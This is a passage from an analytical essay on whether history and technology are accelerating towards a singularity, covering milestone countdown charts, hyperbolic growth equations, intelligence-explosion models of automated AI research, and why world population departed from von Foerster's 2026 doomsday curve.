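Such a list could come from a history with no acceleration. Suppose something equally notable happens every year for a thousand years. A historian picks three events from between one and ten years ago, three from between ten and a hundred, and three from between a hundred and a thousand. That keeps one event in three from the most recent period, one in thirty from the middle one and one in three hundred from the oldest. The events on the list therefore get closer together towards the present, even though notable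 events happened at a steady rate.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the straight line may reflect how people and societies remember the past. He noted that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all contemporary and so might share a bias. He imagined a historian in 1525 looking back at Western printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge around 1540.

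Schmidhuber had made his own list, in which the intervals between the major developments of the last 40,000 years keep halving, so that the developments converge around 2040. He advised readers to be skeptical of it. He was born in 1963 and wanted to see the convergence, so he might have noticed the patterns that suited him and ignored others.

Modis raised the same objection to his own data. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, answers that people are unlikely to forget milestones of the very highest importance, and that his forecasts depend mainly on the six since the Renaissance, which are too recent for any to have been forgotten.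 His answer addresses the forgetting of old events but not the overrating of recent ones, which was the mistake the historian of 1525 made.

Sorting events into intervals can have the same effect as forgetting them. In one version of his 2025 analysis, which covers only human history, Modis sorts 56 major milestones into intervals that lengthen by a constant factor going back in time, and averages the dates in each. If someone did this with events that happened every ten years, from 10 to 1,270 years ago, with each interval twice as long as the one after it, the averages would be 955, 475, 235, 115, 55, 25 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them would halve each time, from 480 years down to 15, so a steady record would appear to accelerate. Sorting can't be the whole explanation, though, since Kurzweil's chart of the separate lists also shows a straight band.

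History may still have accelerated. Kurzweil argues that it should have, because each stage of evolution creates a new capability that the next stage uses to go faster. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024) turn a similar idea into equations. In their model, new things come from combining existing ones, so the more things there are, the more combinations are possible.

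Old timelines would help to show whether the line comes from real acceleration or from people remembering recent events better. If memory produces the line, events should get closer together towards 1800 in timelines printed in 1800, and towards 1900 in those printed in 1900. Quantities such as population are also better evidence than milestones, since a census doesn't depend on which events historians find memorable.

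### Extending the line to the present

The blogger Kevin Drum agreed with much of Kurzweil's argument, but wrote in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* that this chart "cheats" because it stops about thirty years before the present. In September 2005 he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. At that rate, the singularity should have been imminent, rather than forty years away as Kurzweil predicted.

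Drum had found a real problem, though "cheats" is a little harsh, because nobody can plot a milestone until the next one has happened. The Web was about fifteen years old in 2005. If each gap is half the age of the milestone before it, the next milestone should have come around 1998 and three more by 2004, but Kurzweil doesn't name any of them on his chart.

In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly drew a broader conclusion from Drum's chart. He argued that any log-log graph shows a singularity at time zero, which is the present. A chart drawn in 1800 would have shown a singularity in 1800. The singularity would appear near to people at any date, so Kelly called it a phantom.

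Kelly's claim about log-log graphs is wrong, because log axes don't create acceleration by themselves. If events happened 1,000, 900, 800 years ago and so on, every gap is 100 years and the points form a flat line. Even accelerating events needn't pile up at the present. Suppose the gap between events is one year now and doubles with each century further back. It would have been 32 years five centuries ago, two years a century ago and about 1.07 years a decade ago. On log-log axes this curve flattens out as it approaches the present, because exponential acceleration still leaves a nonzero gap today, in this case one year.

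Kelly is closer to the truth about Franklin, who would have seen much the same chart. Counting Modis's milestones back from 1800 instead of 2000 makes almost no difference to the older ones, because two centuries are negligible next to millions of years. The gap after the wheel and writing grows from 50% to 52% of their age. The gap after the printing press changes more, from 59% to 93%, but its point still lies near the line.

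Kurzweil replied to both men that the line can't be extended this way, and in his answer to Kelly he called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only if time is on a linear axis and the quantity is on a log axis, and only after checking that the growth won't saturate. He recommended a different chart in his book, which shows how long new technologies take to reach mass use. The countdown chart was meant only to show that acceleration had happened in the past.

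Kurzweil is right about the future, which a log axis of years before the present can't show. But Drum extended the line only as far as the month before he wrote. Milestones from ten years or one year ago have a place on the axis, and it is fair to ask whether they exist. If the chart shows only past acceleration, as Kurzweil's reply implies, it isn't the countdown its title suggests, and the date of the singularity has to come from other evidence.

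### Fitting the end date

Korotayev, who studies long-run history in Moscow, dropped the assumption that the milestones converge on the present. He took Modis's list without the Big Bang and, following the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, plotted the rate of milestones per year, which is one divided by the gap. He then treated the end date as unknown and looked for the date that gave the best fit. His result, where *t* is the calendar year, was

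rate = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*).

The equation gives about one milestone per century around 1829, when 200 years were left, and about one per thousand years around 29 CE, when 2,000 were left. Each gap is slightly less than half the time remaining. This is the same pattern as in the example of 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years, except that it counts down to 2029.

Korotayev's equation is hyperbolic, whereas Kurzweil calls the acceleration exponential and says the rate of major technical change doubles every decade. In Korotayev's equation, each doubling takes less time than the last. The rate doubled in the thousand years from AD 29 to 1029, and again in the five hundred years from 1029 to 1529. A straight line on the countdown chart therefore contradicts Kurzweil's description of the acceleration as exponential.

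The equation fits the data with an R² of 0.999, where 1 would be a perfect fit, but this isn't strong evidence for 2029. Plotting the gaps against ages counted back from 2000, with no fitted end date, also gives an R² of about 0.999 on log scales. Changing the end date by a few decades hardly affects milestones that are thousands or billions of years old, so only the last few milestones contain much information about the date.

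Other researchers have got different dates from the same milestones. Bellina and colleagues got 2058, give or take 18 years. Part of the difference arises because they count the milestones' ages back from 2020, although Modis had set the present at 2000. Correcting this moves their date to about 2038. They say that the date depends heavily on where the data end, and suggest that the fitting method explains the difference from earlier results.

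They also doubt that the date means much. Their equation has a singularity because it treats milestones as a continuous flow, but milestones come one at a time. When they calculate the dates step by step, the next milestone comes around 2045 and the one after it around 2065, which is later than the supposed singularity. In this version, the gaps between milestones keep shrinking but never reach zero.

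Korotayev's best evidence comes from a second list. Panov had compiled 20 turning points independently, mostly from Russian scientific works, and none of his sources were the same as Modis's. The lists agree closely on both name and date only for the origin of life. Yet Panov's list gives almost the same equation, with 1.886 in place of 2.054 and an end date of 2027. (Bellina and colleagues got 2016 from it.)

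This makes it very unlikely that Modis or Kurzweil produced the line by picking convenient events, but it doesn't rule out a memory bias that Russian and Western scientists share. Also, if people can replace many of the events and still get the same line, the line may reflect how many events they pick from each period rather than anything about the events.

The years since 1995 provide a rough test of Korotayev's equation. Starting from the internet, it puts the next milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. Modis counts only one milestone since the internet, the emergence of AI in 2023. People could add or reject others, such as smartphones or gene editing, depending on whether they wanted to save the equation or refute it. Korotayev himself doesn't expect an explosion. He thinks the end date more probably marks when global evolution starts to slow down.

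### What counts as a milestone, and how important is it?

Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. He thinks the rate of change follows an S-curve and will soon decline. In 2012 he compared this forecast with an exponential one fitted to the same milestones. The exponential forecast put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and by 2022 they would have been six days apart. The S-curve forecast put the next one in 2033. At the time, Modis saw no obvious candidate for the 2009 milestone.

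Modis's argument depends on deciding which events are important enough to count. His 2025 list of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire draws on 128 entries. Some come, as before, from Sagan, Boyer, and his own work with a colleague. ChatGPT supplied another 25, which Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates, but only four scientists contributed extra events, one or two each. ChatGPT learned from human writing which events people write about, so its entries aren't independent evidence of which events matter.

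Even the dates are uncertain. Modis put the domestication of fire at 325,000 years ago in his earlier list and at 700,000 in his later one. But a factor of two moves a point only slightly on the countdown chart.

Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He has no separate measure of importance or change, so he assumes that all the canonical milestones are equally important. The change each one introduces is then a constant divided by the gap before the next. A milestone followed by a gap of 50 years, for example, introduced twice as much change as one followed by a gap of 100. Modis's curve of growing complexity is therefore calculated from the gaps in the countdown chart and adds no new evidence about how much anything changed.

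The assumption of equal importance is hard to defend. If printing mattered twice as much as the internet, its score for change should double. Doubling a score is a small shift on a log chart covering billions of years, but Modis's forecasts depend on the last six milestones, where such differences matter.

Under this scoring rule, a later event can also change the score of an earlier one. Modis had expected AI to arrive around 2033. When he decided that it had arrived in 2023, the gap after the internet shrank from 38 years to 28, and the amount of change he attributed to the internet rose by more than a third, even though the internet's effects between 1995 and 2023 were the same. AI can't be scored until the next milestone, which he expects between 2050 and 2052.

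## What kind of growth reaches infinity on a date?

Korotayev's equation for milestones reaches infinity in 2029, and the line through Roodman's output data reaches it in 2047, but an exponential curve never does. Whether and when a curve reaches infinity depends on how strongly the quantity's size speeds up its own growth. A tiny change in that strength can move the date by centuries or remove it.

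### The power-law equation

Many models of feedback start with this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

*A* is the quantity that is growing, such as an AI system's ability, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment. The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* sets the strength of the feedback. When *r* is 0, *A* rises by the same amount every year. When *r* is 1, doubling *A* makes it rise twice as fast, which is exponential growth. When *r* is 2, doubling *A* makes it rise four times as fast.

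To solve the equation, move everything that contains *A* to the left:

dA / A^r = k dt

Then integrate both sides, which means adding up all the small changes since the start, when *A* was A₀. For any *r* except 1, this gives

1/A₀^(r − 1) − 1/A^(r − 1) = (r − 1)kt

If *r* is above 1, the term 1/A^(r − 1) shrinks as *A* grows, and it reaches zero only when *A* is infinite. Setting it to zero gives the date:

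end date = 1 / ((r − 1) × k × A₀^(r − 1))

The product of the last two factors is the initial growth rate, so the wait is 1 / ((*r* − 1) × initial growth rate). For the hyperbolic quantity that started at 10% a year, *r* was 2, which gives 1 / (1 × 0.1) = 10 years.

The next table shows four quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow by 5% a year.

| *r* | After 20 years | After 100 years | Reaches infinity in year |
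| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | never |
| 1.01 | 2.73 | 169 | 2,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | no value | 40 |

After twenty years the quantities with exponents of 1 and 1.01 differ by half a per cent, but only the one with 1.01 reaches infinity on a date. The roboticist Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, explored the same borderline with algebra software. He had been surprised that an exponent of 2 was enough to produce an infinity. As he lowered the exponent towards 1, the date moved further into the future but never disappeared.

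This is because the doubling times shrink by a constant factor. When *r* is 1.01, each doubling takes 99.3% as long as the one before, instead of half as long, but the times for infinitely many doublings still add up to a finite total.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used an exponent of 2 to calculate a date. In this model, human engineers double AI's level every 18 months. AI starts at one hundredth of the human level, so it catches up in about ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, so its own rising level replaces the fixed human level in the equation and reaches infinity 2.16 years later. Kendiukhov calls the total of about twelve years from 2019 a lower bound. With an exponent of 1.1 after the handover and the same growth rate at that moment, the last stage would take almost 22 years.

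### Faster than exponential, with no end date

Feedback needn't follow a power of *A*. The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a test for any rule of the form dA/dt = f(A). If *A* is rising at a speed of f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the whole wait:

wait = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

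The curve has a vertical asymptote if, and only if, the sum is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition and adds that f(A) must stay above zero so that growth never stalls. Kendiukhov had used the same integral in 2020, and mathematicians call the test the Osgood condition.

A quantity that follows the rule dA/dt = kA log A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity on a date. Suppose two quantities both start at 2 and double in the first year, one with an *r* of 2 and the other following this rule.

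| Doubling | Months it takes when *r* = 2 | Months it takes under kA log A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 6 | 7.0 |
| 3rd | 3 | 5.0 |
| 4th | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 10th | 0.02 | 1.65 |
| First 1,000 together | just under 24 | about 120 |

The doubling time shrinks towards zero in both columns. When *r* is 2, all the doublings fit into two years. Under the other rule, the first thousand doublings take about ten years and the first million about twenty, and there are always more to come. Growth reaches infinity on a date only if the doubling times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

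Growth under A log A is doubly exponential, which means the exponent grows exponentially. The quantity in the table is 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. After ten years it has 309 digits.

Kurzweil preferred this form. Ord quotes a 2003 exchange with Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge in which Kurzweil found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. That is a weak reason for choosing A log A. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits, so a finite world will also stop most doubly exponential curves fairly soon.

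Ord offers a better reason. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each one's output is proportional to the logarithm of *A* because more colleagues give them more people to learn from. Total output is then proportional to *A* log *A*. But he admits that this rule is a narrow case. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 makes growth reach infinity on a date again, as Moravec found in 2003 when he squared it.

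Ord also warns against reading too much into a rising growth rate. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would be super-exponential but the measure would stay finite at every date. Many people would assume from the first three months that it was on a hyperbola. Measurements alone can't show whether growth will reach infinity on a date, because the integral runs to infinity and measurements stop at today's level.

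### Where an exponent above 1 comes from

In most models, this kind of growth comes from multiplying two quantities that both grow. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined a computer science community that keeps adding machines able to do research. The community grows at a rate equal to its budget times the computing power a dollar buys. Computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community, and would double every four years if the community stayed the same size. The community's growth therefore depends on the square of its size, so the exponent is effectively 2.

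Solomonoff's date depends on the budget. He calculated that growth would reach infinity in 4.62 years if a year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to all the human computer scientists. A tenth of that budget gave 11.11 years, and a hundredth gave 21.51. Solving his equation exactly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. With any budget above zero, growth eventually reaches infinity because computing keeps getting cheaper.

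*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. If computers do the research, they add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed. Their speed then increases at a rate proportional to its own square and reaches infinity on a specific date.

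Moravec thought this assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He then tried weaker versions. When computer speed was proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential. But if the number of computers was also proportional to knowledge, total computing power rose with the square of knowledge, and growth again reached infinity in a finite time.

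Recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In Jones's work *A* is the stock of ideas or technology. In models of recursive self-improvement it is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing can do. The other symbols are:

- *L*, the amount of research labour;
- δ (delta), the productivity of each researcher;
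- λ (lambda), the effect of adding researchers. Jones kept it at 1 or below, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work;
- β (beta), how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on *A* is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones got exponential growth by letting the number of researchers grow exponentially.

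AI changes this by letting the research produce its own labour. If AI does all the work, research labour equals the computing power available, *C*, times the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays constant, this is the power-law equation with *r* = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is larger than β, which means the extra labour from better software outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

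Suppose λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, so that *r* is 1.3. Doubling efficiency doubles the research workforce, which increases its output by 74%. Ideas also become harder to find, but the growth rate still rises by 23%, so the next doubling takes less time. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8 instead, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 19%, and efficiency does not reach infinity on any date.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines *r* differently, as λ divided by β, but both versions cross 1 at the same point. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes that article's central values, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. The equation then reaches infinity in 16.65 months. The paper presents this as an illustration because the estimates are very uncertain.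 A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the workforce more than doubles its output, which is the opposite of the crowding effect Jones had in mind.

Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random times, which changes when growth reaches infinity but not whether it does. If each improvement doubles efficiency, growth reaches infinity after 19 months on average, with a 5% chance of getting there before about 10 months and a 5% chance of taking longer than about 32. By contrast, some of Kendiukhov's simulations had no explosion within their 200 periods. The results differ because Li and colleagues allow only improvements, while Kendiukhov's random shocks can also set AI back.

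The Jones-based model makes the large assumptions that research is fully automated and that computing power is the only other input. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest AI models grow. Nobody yet knows whether they do. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion of efficiency or labour rather than of intelligence, because better software in the model only adds researchers of the same quality. He thinks this makes it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

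Feedback can also come through the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), research in one sector helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. A simple simulation with full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors reached infinity within six years.

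### Generation time

The equations so far assume that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice someone has to design, train and deploy a better AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip round this loop the generation time. A microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker has a generation time of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. The generation time for AI is much longer. Chan and colleagues note that a training run alone can take three months or more.

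With a fixed generation time, *A* can't reach infinity on any date, however large the gains are, because only finitely many generations come before that date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose each generation adds A² to *A* and takes a year. Starting from 1, the values after successive years are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², also starting from 1, *A* reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

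Only generation times that shrink towards zero can produce an infinity. Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they now work twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

After each doubling, the time left until the four-year mark equals the time that doubling took, so the total time approaches four years. Every doubling happens before then, and computer speed passes every finite level.

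| Doubling | Time it takes | Speed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 8 |
| 10th | 34 hours | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | about 1 million |
| 30th | 0.12 seconds | about 1 billion |

The table also shows that, for the model to hold, chip factories would have to produce and install the twentieth generation of computers in two minutes.

Ord proves that *A* reaches infinity on a date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and *A* eventually passes every level. The finite sum allows infinitely many generations to happen before a fixed date, when otherwise only finitely many could. It then hardly matters how much each generation adds. Even gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, because their total has no limit.

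As a result, a quantity that never reaches infinity can grow far faster for years than one that does. In one of Ord's examples, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation multiplies *A* by 2 to the power of *A*. If the unit is a year and *A* starts at 1, *A* has 620 digits after 25 months. But the generation times add up without limit, so *A* never reaches infinity. In his other example, the generation times shrink slightly faster (the *n*th is 1 divided by *n* to the power 1.01), and successive generations add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to *A*. Here *A* reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, though a year before that it has gained only about 461.

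People living through the first example would call it an explosion, while people living through the second would see little change for about a century. So whether a curve reaches infinity on a date is a poor guide to how explosive its growth will be.

Doubling time can mislead in a similar way. In the example with yearly generations, each year contains more doublings than the last, so the average doubling time shrinks towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. This is why Ord suggests asking AI companies to report their generation times.

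Li and colleagues reach much the same result with a model in which *A* changes continuously, but research labour depends on the software that existed a fixed time earlier. Any delay, however short, removes the infinity. With a three-month delay and the central values above, the logarithm of *A* eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so growth is doubly exponential. The proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately, for instance one where a model can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. Ord answers that such quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and would soon run out of improvements if the model itself stayed the same.

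### When generation time stops shrinking

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as developing new machines for making chips, take decades, and each loop probably has a minimum length. If every generation improves *A* by the same proportion, he expects an intelligence explosion to go through several phases. It begins with exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes super-exponential. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually *A* approaches a limit and the curve flattens into an S-shape.

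Suppose *A* starts at 1 and doubles with each generation. The first generation takes 16 months, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, until the length of a generation reaches a minimum.

| Month | No floor | Floor of 1 month | Floor of 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 28 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 31 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 32 | infinite | 64 | 16 |
| 44 | no value | 262,144 | 128 |

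If the doubling time can't fall below one month, *A* reaches 64 by the date when it would otherwise have become infinite, then grows 4,096-fold over the next year. If the doubling time can't fall below four months, *A* grows eightfold over that year.

### Does a model have to hold to the end?

A model that predicts infinity can still be useful. Ord says he isn't sure anyone working on these models believes the infinity will happen. Solomonoff said in 1985 that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He used his own model only to argue that the scientific community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years before the "infinity point".

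An exponential equation also goes wrong if extended far enough, but biologists still use one for the early growth of a population, before crowding matters. Ord makes the same case for hyperbolic growth. It may describe only a short period, but *A* can multiply many times in that period, and an equation that predicts this better than an exponential is useful. In the table, the column with no floor matches the column with a one-month floor exactly until month 31.

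This seems right, but anyone who uses the defence has to say how far the model holds. If the floor is four months, the equation stops working at 8, and if it is one month, at 32. The power-law equation doesn't include the floor, so the floor has to be estimated from evidence about training runs, experiments and factories. The defence also changes the meaning of the end date, which becomes the latest date by which something the model leaves out must have taken over.

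AI progress also doesn't have to be super-exponential to be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the curve would keep its shape, but people would face a decade of progress every year.

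## Why did world population not follow the curve that ended on 13 November 2026?

World population is the clearest test of an equation with an end date, because the date has now passed. The curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960 reached infinity on 13 November 2026, when about 8.3 billion people were alive. The population stayed fairly close to the curve for some 35 years after 1960, then lagged far behind it, mainly because birth rates dropped. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended lowering birth rates, but their equation had no term for this.

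### How the equation works

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, started from the rule that a population grows each year by a fraction *a*, its birth rate minus its death rate.

The authors let *a* rise with the number of people, *N*, because they thought that in humans cooperation would outweigh crowding. People can form coalitions, until the whole species is in effect one player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition should cope better with hazards and live better. Their equation for this was

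a = a₀ × N^(1/k)

The constants a₀ and *k* had to come from data. The authors took their 24 population estimates mostly from encyclopedias, almanacs and yearbooks, and left out any that seemed to copy another. The best fit, with *t* as the calendar year, was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7% (the root mean square deviation). The end date had an error of 5.5 years either way. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the exact day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

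With *k* at 0.99, this is the power-law equation with an exponent of about 2.01, so each doubling takes roughly half of the time that is left. In 1960, 67 years were left, so the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after it 17. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" said that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Under its formula, this would happen very late, because each person would still have at least a square metre of land until about eleven hours before the end.

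Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot were confident in the date. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his own time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extending their data by only 4% in time, but that extension included all of the growth from 2.8 billion people to infinity.

The curve fits early population less well. Extended backwards, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, a result the original paper treated as a joke. More seriously, it gives about 95 million people at the time of Christ and 126 million in the year 500. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) compiled 206 population figures and found a nearly constant population of around 200 million for more than five centuries of antiquity.

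### The formula against the record

The next table compares the formula with rounded UN estimates, in billions of people. The third column shows growth from the formula's 1960 value at a constant rate of about 1.5% a year, the formula's growth rate for 1960.

| Year | Doomsday formula | Constant growth rate | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
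| 1980 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 2024 | 63 | 7.2 | 8.2 |

Up to 2000, the doomsday formula matched world population more closely than constant growth did. In the 1970s and 1980s it also did better than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists it with other follow-ups.

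The fact that world population was ahead of the curve was weaker support for the curve than it sounds. Population was already about 7% above the curve in 1960. The lead grew to about 12% in 1970 but had shrunk to 6% by 1990. Plotting the lead would have shown that population had begun to grow more slowly than the curve.

People give different dates for when the gap opened, partly because they measure different things. The growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, according to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). In the 1970s the world added roughly 0.7 billion people, about as many as the formula predicted, but in the 1990s it added 0.9 billion when the formula predicted 1.9 billion. According to a Canadian Mathematical Society (2010) abstract, the population was still ahead of the formula at the halfway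 point in 1994, and by the formula in my table the two cross within about a year of that. On a chart the difference is hard to see until around 2000, the date given in Physics of Risk's *End of the world in 2026?*.

Since then growth has been close to linear. Dotyk's *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026* quotes UN figures from 2022, when the population reached eight billion. It had grown by one billion since 2010 and by two billion since 1998, so each billion took about twelve years.

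### Births and deaths

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" starts with separate terms for births and deaths, then combines them into a single growth rate, *a*, that depends only on the size of the population. Because *a* has to rise as the population grows, the equation cannot describe a growing population in which people are having fewer children.

Demographers call what happened the demographic transition, which the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) describes as a historic shift towards longer lives and smaller families. Death rates usually fall before birth rates.

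| Stage | Births per 1,000 people | Deaths per 1,000 people | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the transition | 40 | 38 | 0.2% |
| Deaths have fallen | 40 | 15 | 2.5% |
| Births are falling too | 20 | 10 | 1.0% |
| After the transition | 10 | 11 | −0.1% |

Population growth speeds up more than twelvefold between the first two stages, although families have no more children than before. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) gives this acceleration as the main cause of the real population explosion. Medicine, hygiene and better food supplies let more children survive. Parents then had fewer children, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities. The worldwide average fell from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2 now, according to the demographer Frank Swiaczny in Rhein-Zeitung's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*.

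Falling death rates can speed up growth by only a limited amount. If nobody in the hypothetical country died, its population would grow by only 4% a year. The doomsday formula requires growth of 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age, each of them gave birth every year, and nobody died, the population would grow by 25% a year, and the formula passes even that rate in late 2022. So the population was bound to leave the curve before the end date whatever parents decided, though their decisions made it leave decades earlier.

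Von Foerster and colleagues' idea about cooperation may still be partly right, and the economist Michael Kremer later built a model on the related idea that more people produce more ideas. Von Foerster's group was also broadly right that food production would keep up. Their mistake was to treat *a* as a measure of living standards. For a long time better living standards did raise *a*, because fewer people died, but later improvements were accompanied by smaller families, and *a* fell.

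The 1960 article proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep the population at a chosen level. Since nobody wanted shorter lives, it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, so the world has roughly met that target without a peoplo-stat. This happened mostly through the choices of individual families, although some governments, China's above all, used coercion. The historian Alan MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, finds the article unclear about whether its authors had birth control or coercion in mind.

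One could defend the article as a conditional statement, because its subtitle says the population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over the past two millennia. Falling birth rates don't refute that. But the article also makes a forecast, because it claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years.

### Plotting one over the population

Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, re-examined the curve using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/*N* instead of the population *N*. If a population grows hyperbolically, 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year, so on ordinary axes it forms a straight line that reaches zero at the end date. For example, if a population grows from one billion to two billion in a hundred years, 1/*N* falls from 1 to 1/2, with *N* in billions, and at that rate it will reach zero in another hundred years. This chart can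 be drawn without first choosing an end date, which a log-log plot requires.

The steep line on Yakovenko's chart runs only from about 1700 to 2000, and extending it gives a date of 2030. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE and somewhat faster after that. Around 1700 its speed quadrupled, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His curve for the earlier period reaches infinity in 3130. If he is right, a statistician in 1700 with good data would have predicted a doomsday about eleven centuries later than von Foerster's, which makes the claim about Elizabeth I hard to believe.

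Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues also find that the doomsday equation fits world population for about 290 years, after which the pattern reverses for six decades. They suggest that AI may avoid a singularity in a similar way, because every system has constraints. The analogy is weak, since population growth slowed when parents had fewer children, and the researchers identify nothing comparable in AI.

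The fit made the end date look more certain than it was. Yakovenko notes that Johansen and Sornette, using data up to 2000, tried end dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. They got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 instead of 0.99. All three curves fitted the data reasonably well, because a small change in the exponent can make up for a 20-year difference in the date.

After 2000 the points on Yakovenko's chart rise above the straight line. He therefore replaced the hyperbola with a curve that comes close to infinity and turns away. Leaving out a small correction for earlier centuries, it is

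N = 2.63 × 10¹¹ / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

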